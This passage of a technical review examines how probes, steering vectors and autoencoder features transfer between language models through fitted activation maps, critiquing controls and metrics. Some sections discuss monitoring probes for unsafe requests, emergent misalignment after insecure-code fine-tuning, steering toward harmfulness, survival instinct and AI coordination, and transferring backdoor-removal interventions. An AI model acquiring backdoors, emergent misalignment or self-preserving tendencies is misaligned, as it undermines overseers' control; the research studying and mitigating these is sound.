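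A third concept, which the study calls "unknown", separates trivia questions that a model failed in all six attempts from those it got right at least once. Steering towards it makes the model decline to answer more often. After mapping, Qwen's direction had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's, but steering Gemma with it still raised the share of uncertain wrong answers that became refusals by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random direction. The study didn't test the reverse of the mapped direction, which would have been a useful further control.

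Probes can also still work after the concept direction has rotated considerably. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to models that developers had made by training those base models further. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but on the test set that supplied the training prompts, the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

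### How firm the gap is

Probes may not transfer much better than steering directions do, since AUC makes losses look small when the target's own probe is nearly perfect. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d'$ is the gap between the class averages in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.66. A transferred probe that loses a third of that separation still has an AUC of about 0.90 and so keeps 84% of the above-chance performance. On the $d'$ scale, the probes in the study kept 65–79%, and the steering share was smaller in nine comparisons instead of eleven. The "unknown" concept is less affected by this ceiling. There the probes kept 82–92% of $d'$, while the differences of means kept 30–79% of their effect.

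The probing and steering results also use different vectors, the best probe for probing and the difference of means for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used one intermediate direction for both, steering transferred almost perfectly in three of the six truthfulness pairs and at 40–50% in the others, while the probes kept roughly 80–100%. Part of the gap therefore depends on which directions researchers transfer.

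Some of the loss may come from the maps. Their R² was 0.48–0.70 on new neutral text but only 0.13–0.47 on the texts about the concepts, since R² depends on what varies in the texts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore don't conclude that any pair of models fails to share a concept. Total R² also poorly predicted which directions would transfer. For truthfulness, the map from Gemma to Qwen had the lowest R² on the concept texts (0.13) but the best steering transfer (69%), while the map from Llama to Gemma had the highest R² (0.26) and the worst transfer (44%).

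Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as at least 80% and weak sharing as less than 50%. Only the truthfulness comparison from Llama to Gemma showed strong probe sharing and weak steering sharing. For sentiment, sharing into Qwen was strong on both measures from either source. In most of the nine inconclusive comparisons, the steering share fell between the two thresholds. The evidence for a gap between probe and steering sharing is strongest for "unknown", where the gap doesn't depend on the scale, but it still comes from the same three models.

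### Maps trained in both directions at once

Fitting the two maps separately has the disadvantage that going from A to B and back needn't return to the starting point. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen and colleagues avoided this by training both maps together. Their loss adds the reconstruction errors in both directions to the errors of the two round trips:

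$$\|Ma+m-b\|^2+\|Nb+n-a\|^2+\alpha\|N(Ma+m)+n-a\|^2+\alpha\|M(Nb+n)+m-b\|^2 .$$

The last two terms pull $NM$ and $MN$ towards the identity, where the two rules preserve the effect of a push on a probe's score. $NM$ and $MN$ can't both equal the identity when the widths differ, because going from the larger space to the smaller one and back loses some dimensions. The researchers set $\alpha=1$, trained on ordinary web text, and paired a smaller model with a larger one from the same family (Pythia, GPT-2 or Gemma-2). Sending the smaller model's activations to the larger one and back raised the smaller model's prediction loss by less than 1%. When the activations went only one way and the larger model finished the computation, the loss was 11–39% higher than the larger model's own.

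Transferring a sparse autoencoder from A to B requires both rules, because its encoder weights work as probes and its decoder directions as displacements. Applying A's autoencoder to B means mapping B's activation into A with $N$, computing the feature values, rebuilding the activation and mapping the result back with $M$. If a feature has encoder weights $e$ and decoder direction $d$ in A, the equivalent feature in B has encoder weights $N^\top e$ and decoder direction $Md$. Using only one of the rules for both would generally produce incorrect feature values or an incorrect reconstruction.

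The transferred autoencoders were usable but much worse than the originals. The share of unexplained variance rose from 21% in the small Gemma model to 42% in the large one, and from 17% to 52% for Pythia. The transferred autoencoders can't fully cover the larger model's space because their directions span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. In the larger Pythia model, using them as the starting point for further training saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach a given high level of explained variance.

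Chen and colleagues also trained probes on Pythia-70m for eight classification tasks and used them on Pythia-160m without retraining. Probes on the full activations were about as accurate as those trained on Pythia-160m itself. Probes built from a few autoencoder features did well on most tasks but poorly on identifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining these probes on the same transferred features brought their accuracy close to that of probes trained on Pythia-160m, so the features still contained the needed information and only the old weights were unsuitable.

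### Language steering between Gemma models

Chen and colleagues moved language directions between Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Each direction was the mean activation on text in one language minus the mean on English text. The table gives the share of responses in the intended language for some of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own direction | 2B, direction from 9B | 9B, own direction | 9B, direction from 2B |
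|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |

German and Spanish transferred well both ways, but Czech and Hungarian hardly transferred at all. Across all 20 languages, the smaller model responded in the intended language 54% of the time with its own directions and 29% with transferred ones. Languages more common in web text tended to transfer better. The maps were trained on web text, so rare languages contributed little to the error that training minimized.

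The French result for the larger model is odd because the transferred direction worked far better than the native one. Dutch, Italian and Portuguese show the same pattern. The larger model's native directions scored below 10% for nine of the 20 languages, and those nine are consecutive when sorted by language code, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro). That looks more like a fault in the experiment than a property of the model. Native directions averaged 54% and transferred ones 18% over the other 11 languages, compared with 32% and 22% over all 20, so the overall averages make the transfer look better than it probably is.

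Directions for following instructions about format transferred less well than those for common languages. Chen and colleagues suspect the map caused this, because they computed these directions at the end of chat prompts, after formatting tokens that don't occur in ordinary web text.

### Probes between small models from different families

All of those pairs share a family, a tokenizer and training data. An informal test, posted on a forum in 2026 by a newcomer to interpretability, suggests that probes carry over less well between models that don't. It used the probe rule with maps fitted on 10,000 general texts. A sports-news probe carried from Llama-3.2 1B to the 3B model in the same family was 97% accurate, compared with 98.6% for the native probe. Between Gemma-2 2B and a 1.5B Qwen model, a sports-news probe was only 71% accurate, a toxicity probe 64% and a sentiment probe about 50%,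 which is chance for two classes.

This is weak evidence that the families represent the concepts differently, since only one pair crossed families. Accuracy is also harsher than AUC because it depends on a fixed cut-off. If a map fitted on general text misplaces the average of the task texts, every score shifts by the same amount, and accuracy can fall to 50% even though the ranking is unchanged. The fitting may also have failed. Fitting on a task's own texts normally helps, but a map fitted on the news texts reached only 50% on the news task, compared with 71% for the map fitted on general text.

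Probes can transfer well between larger models from different families. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes on trivia tasks with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width. Probes trained on one model and applied directly to the other's activations had an average AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The average rose to 0.94 when the researchers described each activation by its relation to 300 shared examples, as in the anchor methods of Maiorca and of Kim and Han.

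## Behavioural tests of a mapped direction

A mapped direction can be close to the native one and still fail to change the second model's output in the same way. It can also be far from the native direction and have the same effect. Suppose that the later layers of model B turn an activation into a score, such as the log-probability of a word. A small push $\delta$ changes that score by about

$$\Delta y\approx g^\top\delta,$$

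where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. If $g=(1,1)$, pushes along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ raise the score equally, although the cosine between them is 0. If $g=(1,-2)$, a push along $(1,0)$ raises the score by 1, while a push along $(0.8,0.6)$ lowers it by 0.4, although the cosine between them is 0.8.

Steering tests whether B's later layers respond to a direction, which cosine and R² can't do. But half of all directions have a positive inner product with $g$, so a rise in the intended score is weak evidence unless researchers compare it with the effect of steering along other directions.

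### Choosing the controls

Steering the target model with its own direction shows how large an effect is possible. In *Cross-architecture steering transfer in language models* (2026), Agarwal moved directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models and used the best positive strength for each pair. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports the resulting win rates as 71.0% for transferred directions, 68.0% for the target's own and 65.7% for the baseline. These rates measure how often steering had an effect but not how large it was.

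The advantage of transferred directions isn't statistically significant (p = 0.14). A more serious problem is that the native directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points. Even a complete failure to transfer would have lowered the win rate by only about that much, so these averages can hardly show where transfer fails.

Steering with random directions shows how much of an effect comes from simply disturbing the model. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the probability a chat model gives to one of two answers. On questions about coordinating with other AIs, Qwen2-7B gave the concept's answer a probability of 9%, and its own steering vector raised this to 11%. Vectors that had passed through a matrix of random numbers, and so had nothing to do with coordination, raised it to 49%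 and 51%. They probably disrupted the model so badly that it chose between the answers more or less at random, which would look like successful steering for any concept that starts at 9%.

A random matrix can make a vector much longer, so a fair control uses several random directions of the same length as the mapped one. Researchers often also test a direction perpendicular to the mapped one, but this adds little because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is already nearly perpendicular to it. Directions from the wrong concept, layer or source model are more demanding controls because they tend to lie where real activations vary. If the mapped direction for London makes a model write about dogs as often as the mapped direction for dogs does, the map hasn't transferred either concept.

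Steering vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because the model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore matched their steering strengths by the effect on neutral sentences. In their test on trivia questions, they also measured every change against a fresh run without steering, and they never steered a question with a direction computed from that question.

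Suppressing a behaviour is weaker evidence than producing one, because an intervention that damages a model can easily stop it from doing something but is unlikely to make it write about chess. Evidence from suppression therefore depends more on the controls.

### When random directions work as well

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed tested whether a behaviour could be suppressed, using controls of equal length. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on about 6,000 examples of insecure code, then counted how many responses to 115 prompts contained code or referred to insecure code. The count rose from 4 in every model to 43 in Gemma, 50 in Ministral, 72 in Llama and 76 in Qwen.

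Each model's direction was its mean final-layer activation after the fine-tuning minus the mean before. Subtracting this direction reduced the count by 21 to 51. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random and perpendicular directions of the same length changed the count by at most 2. The result for Gemma was less clear, because one random direction failed the test and three others passed.

Syed then carried the directions between models with ridge maps. Six of the twelve transfers reduced the count substantially.

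| Transfer | Count before | Count after | Controls that achieved at least half the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen to Llama | 79 | 33 | Random, perpendicular, wrong layer or source |
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 | 27 | Random, wrong layer or source |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 | 30 | Random, perpendicular |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 | 56 | Random, perpendicular, wrong layer or source |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 | 35 | Random, perpendicular, wrong layer or source |
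| Ministral to Llama | 82 | 69 | Random, perpendicular, wrong layer or source |

Syed concludes from the controls that the mapped directions have real effects, but that these effects aren't specific to the direction, and suggests that the target's activation space is sensitive to disturbance near the misalignment axis. Without the controls, the reduction from 79 to 33 would have looked like a successful transfer, since Llama's own direction did only slightly better.

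The length of the mapped vectors seems a simpler explanation. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, random directions had little effect when they were as long as the model's own direction, but large effects when they were as long as the mapped vector. Apart from the particular random draw, these tests differ mainly in vector length, so the mapped vectors were probably much longer than the models' own directions. A ridge map fitted on only 115 prompts could easily cause this, because it can greatly stretch directions along which the source model's activations hardly vary.

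If so, the experiment shows that the pushes were too strong, but not whether a weaker push along the mapped directions would have been specific. Syed tried three strengths, all set as fractions of the mapped vector. Scaling the mapped vectors to the length of the native ones would settle the question.

The pattern of failures is consistent with this explanation. No direction from Llama reduced the count in any other model, and no direction from another model reduced it in Gemma. Llama had the smallest separation between its activations before and after fine-tuning (an effect size of 19), and Gemma had by far the largest (614). Syed takes the effect size to reflect how far fine-tuning moved the activations. The vectors mapped from Llama may have been too short to affect the other models, and those mapped from any other model may have been too short to affect Gemma.

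Some of the smaller differences could also be noise. When Syed generated responses twice from the same fine-tuned Llama without steering, the counts were 72 and 83. That gap of 11 is almost as large as the reduction of 13 from Ministral to Llama.

### Carrying concept vectors with maps fitted on text

Huang and colleagues report much better results with eleven concepts, including harmfulness, happiness, fear and corrigibility. They used the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. For each pair of models, they fitted an unpenalized least-squares map between the activations at the last token of the same texts, then used it to transfer steering vectors from one model to the other.

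The first experiment used the same texts to fit the map and to compute the steering vector. The mapped vectors steered about as well as native ones, but this was almost guaranteed. With fewer texts than coordinates, an unpenalized map can usually fit the activations exactly, and an exact map carries A's difference of means onto B's own, regardless of what the two models have in common. The results for the seven concepts whose vectors are differences of means are consistent with this. For survival instinct, steering with Llama2's own vector gave the concept's answer a probability of 60.00%, and the vectors mapped from the other two models gave 59.95% and 59.97%. For the other four concepts, the steering vector is the first principal component of the differences between paired texts. An exact map turns this component into a weighted sum of B's own differences, which isn't quite B's native vector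 but comes entirely from B's responses to the concept.

The same problem affects their finding that a small model can steer a large one. Qwen2-0.5B's harmfulness vector produced harmful responses at most 54% of the time in Qwen2-0.5B, but 88% of the time when mapped into Qwen2-7B, the same rate as Qwen2-7B's own vector. Since the map was again learned from the concept's own texts, the small model may have contributed very little to this result.

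The second experiment is more informative. Huang and colleagues fitted the map on texts about a different concept, then applied it to the original vector. The table gives averages over the three target models and, for mapped vectors, over the six ordered pairs.

| Concept and measure | No steering | Target's own vector | Map from the concept's own texts | Map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
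| Harmful responses | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Happiness, rated 0–10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear, rated 0–10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Corrigibility, probability of the answer | 67% | 85% | 86% | 80% |
| Survival instinct, probability of the answer | 45% | 58% | 58% | 58% |

A map fitted without harmfulness data still raised the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 51%, an increase that disturbance alone would be unlikely to cause. Fear hardly transferred, possibly because texts about another concept don't cover what distinguishes fear, and the pseudoinverse in the map's formula sends to zero any part of a vector outside the span of the fitting activations. Corrigibility and survival instinct may have transferred better because the dataset presents every concept as questions with two answers, so the fitting texts had the same format as texts about these concepts.

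Huang and colleagues count 17 failures among 216 cases in this experiment, but their published table contains 108 comparisons, and the steered model did worse than the unsteered one in 22 of them. Sixteen of the 22 come from an AI model's ratings of open-ended answers. In seven of the 22, the target's own vector also did worse than no steering, so the map may not be the cause.

*Atlas-Alignment* uses no texts selected for a concept to fit its maps. Puri and colleagues took labelled features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B and carried them into other language models with maps fitted on 500,000 sequences of general text. They built ten concepts from these features and steered each model on 32 prompts. A language model then judged whether each continuation expressed the concept. If $r_0$ is the share that expressed it without steering and $r_\lambda$ the share at strength $\lambda$,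 their score is

$$f=100\times\max_\lambda\frac{r_\lambda-r_0}{1-r_0},$$

so 100 means that every continuation expressed the concept at the best strength. With a Procrustes map, the score was about 24 for GPT-2 and for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Random directions scored less than 2 in both. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Procrustes scored 85 when the researchers steered several layers at once, compared with 2 for random directions. Taking the best strength favours any direction whose effect fluctuates, but the random directions had the same advantage and gained almost nothing from it.

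Puri and colleagues also ran the steered text back through Gemma. The activation of the features they had used to build the concept rose by an average of 3.9, compared with 0.03 for random directions. Damaging a model is unlikely to make it write about a chosen topic, so this is better evidence than the suppression of code. A control using the mapped direction for a different topic would make the evidence stronger.

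The result depends heavily on the choice of map. In the same Llama test, linear regression scored only 7, while using the correlation between each pair of features in the two models scored 48. If Puri and colleagues had tried only regression, the result would have looked like weak evidence of shared directions, even though a rotation fitted on the same texts transferred the concepts well. Procrustes directions also kept much of the native effect.

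### Backdoors and nonlinear maps

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred backdoor-removing interventions between language models in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. They learned maps between the activation spaces of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and report that the transferred steering vectors changed the outputs predictably, including when the vectors came from a smaller model.

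In a related forum post, Oozeer and colleagues report a 96% transfer rate for steering vectors between models of the same family that they had fine-tuned on identical backdoor data. These models probably represent the backdoor in similar ways because they learned it from the same examples. The result shows that a map can transfer the intervention between models, but not that independently trained models would develop the same direction.

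Some of their maps are autoencoders, which are nonlinear. With a linear map $M$, a push $\delta$ becomes $M\delta$ at every activation. With a nonlinear map $F$, it becomes

$$F(a+\delta)-F(a),$$

which generally depends on the starting activation $a$. One direction in A can therefore correspond to different directions in B for different inputs. Successful transfer through such a map can show that the intervention works in both models without showing that a single direction is responsible in both.

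Oozeer and colleagues also use autoencoder maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version to switch between the two models' behaviours. These maps convert the whole activation, so they transfer much more than one concept direction.

### Replacing whole states

Zhang and Xin tested a stronger intervention, replacing one model's activations with activations mapped from another. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), they fitted a linear map from layer 8 of Pythia-160M to layer 16 of Pythia-410M, each about two-thirds of the way through its model. They scaled the target activations to length 1 before fitting, and on these scaled activations the map had an R² of 0.88 and an average cosine of 0.97.

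Researchers gave a smaller and a larger model the same 396 questions, each with a passage of context and requiring several steps of reasoning. They then inserted the smaller model's mapped activations into the larger model and checked whether the larger model's answer contained the correct word or phrase.

| Intervention in the larger model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Reinserting its own activations | 8.8% |
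| Adding a small mapped vector | 9.3% |
| Blending in the mapped activations at a strength of 0.3 | 4.9% |
| Replacing its activations with mapped ones, rescaled to the native length | 0.8% |
| Replacing its activations with mapped ones, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Replacing them with mapped activations from a different question | 0.5–0.6% |
| Replacing them with random vectors of the native length | 0% |

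The mapped activations had an average length of 0.85, compared with 69 for the native ones, because the researchers had fitted the map to vectors of length 1. The layers rescale their inputs, but an activation that short is still a problem because the outputs that later blocks add to it soon outweigh it. But restoring the length helped very little.

A cosine of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. Two vectors of equal length with that cosine are separated by

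$$\sqrt{2-2\times0.9735}\approx0.23$$

of their length. The replacement therefore introduces an error nearly a quarter as large as the activation itself, and it does so throughout the prompt. If activations for different texts share a large common part, most of the cosine may come from that part, while the error falls on what distinguishes one question from another. An R² of 0.88 leaves 12% of the variance unpredicted, which is plenty of room for the details needed to answer a question.

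The control with activations from the wrong question supports this reading. Activations from the right question gave 3 correct answers out of 396 after rescaling, compared with about 2 in the control. Zhang and Xin infer from the control's failure that the mapped activations carry information about the particular question, but both scores are too close to zero to show that the activations contained any usable information about it.

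Adding a small mapped vector did no harm, but it didn't improve the answers either. This isn't surprising, because the larger model already had the whole question and the smaller model had little information to add. Giving the larger model a text written by the smaller one instead of the context didn't help either (8.3%). Without some intervention that raises the score, the experiment can't distinguish a bad map from a message that wasn't useful to the receiver. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, this task and a receiver that answers fewer than one question in ten correctly.

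### How replacement differs from steering

Steering and replacement place different demands on the map. When researchers add a mapped direction, B keeps its own activation $b$ and receives

$$b+\alpha M\delta ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. Only the map's error along one vector matters. When they replace the activation, B receives

$$Ma+m=b+e ,$$

where the error $e$ can point in any direction. The map now has to be accurate along every direction that B's later layers use, including many that are unrelated to the concept.

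The earlier toy models show that either test can succeed when the other fails. In case 3, the models share the truth feature but have different strong features. Adding the mapped truth direction works perfectly, but replacing the activation would erase all of B's information about formality. In case 2, the models share the length feature but not truth. Replacement preserves 99% of the variance, but the mapped truth direction is zero, so adding it has no effect.

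Zhang and Xin's negative result therefore doesn't count against the studies that steer with one mapped direction. Replacement also doesn't always fail this badly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the larger models, including a Pythia model, still predicted ordinary text tolerably well from a smaller model's mapped activations. However, a model can predict ordinary text this well and still lose the details it needs to answer a hard question.

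A test between the two would replace only the concept's value. If $v$ is B's concept direction, scaled to length 1, and $\hat b$ is the activation predicted from A, researchers could give B

$$b'=b+\big(v^\top\hat b-v^\top b\big)v .$$

This leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If $\hat b$ comes from A's response to a different input, one that has the concept when B's input doesn't, B's output should change to reflect the concept. Unlike adding an average direction, this test would use A's value for a particular input, and it would avoid most of the damage caused by replacing the whole activation.

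### Maps fitted to behaviour

So far the maps have come from matching activations or concept directions. Researchers can also fit a map so that the receiving model behaves correctly. The oldest method of this kind is model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. If $B_{\text{late}}$ is the later part of B, $y_i$ is the correct output for input $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss, the stitching map is

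$$S=\arg\min_S\sum_i \ell\big(B_{\text{late}}(Sa_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The objective doesn't include B's own activations, so $S$ can send $a_i$ anywhere in B's space as long as B then gives the right answer. Despite the title of *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen and colleagues trained their maps to reconstruct activations instead.

Grant's *Model Alignment Search* (2025) fits more restricted maps to behaviour. It trains an orthogonal transformation for each network so that the receiving network behaves as it should when only part of its transformed activation is replaced with the other network's. This comes closer to testing a single shared variable, since the rest of the receiver's activation stays in place.

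Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) argue in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that success with a behaviour-fitted map does not show that two networks represent the same information. They successfully stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers, and did the same with clustered random noise in place of a network's activations.

Noise can pass a behavioural test. Suppose B recognizes handwritten digits, and we represent each digit by a cluster of random vectors around its own centre. These vectors identify the digit but contain no information about what it looks like. A linear map can still send the ten centres exactly to ten activations that make B answer "0", "1" and so on, just as it can fit any small set of concept directions to any other. If the clusters are tight enough, B will also classify new points from them correctly, so testing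 on held-out points from the same ten clusters doesn't detect the problem.

### Fitting the map without the concept

One reply is that studies of concept directions usually fit their maps without using the behaviour they later test. A reconstruction map isn't trained to make B write about London or produce harmful text, so its training can't have produced a shortcut to that output.

Reconstruction does have a different objective from stitching, but that isn't enough by itself, because the way training examples are paired can supply the labels that stitching takes from the correct answers. Suppose we pair each noise vector with B's activation on a picture of the same digit and fit a reconstruction map. Least squares will send each cluster of noise vectors to roughly the average of B's activations for that digit, and B will probably classify many of them correctly.

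The noise no longer passes if we fit the map on nine digits and test it on the tenth, because the tenth centre is unrelated to the other nine, so the map can't predict its place in B. An actual image network might pass, since it could represent a 7 partly through strokes that also occur in a 1 or a 4. Passing would then be evidence that both networks relate the held-out digit to the others in similar ways.

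This favours the second experiment by Huang and colleagues over their first, and also the emotion directions that Xing and colleagues steered with after fitting a map on ImageNet. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to images and video, using a map fitted only on benign data to transfer a safety direction from a language model to visual generators.

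Fitting a map on general text is a weaker safeguard than excluding the tested concept from the text. The 500,000 sequences used in *Atlas-Alignment* had no labels for its ten concepts, but they presumably included plenty of text about London. A map could use that text to learn where each model represents the city. It would still capture a correspondence between the models, but that correspondence might reflect only that both respond to the same words.

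Even when a map is fitted without using the behaviour, its effect may not be specific to the mapped direction. Syed fitted the ridge maps on aligned activations, not misaligned ones, and random directions still produced much of the same effect as the mapped directions. Researchers also choose the layer and strength after fitting the map, often by looking at the behaviour. Agarwal used the best strength for each pair of models. Syed fixed the strengths beforehand in a separate test on 12 new prompts, but that test used only each model's own direction.
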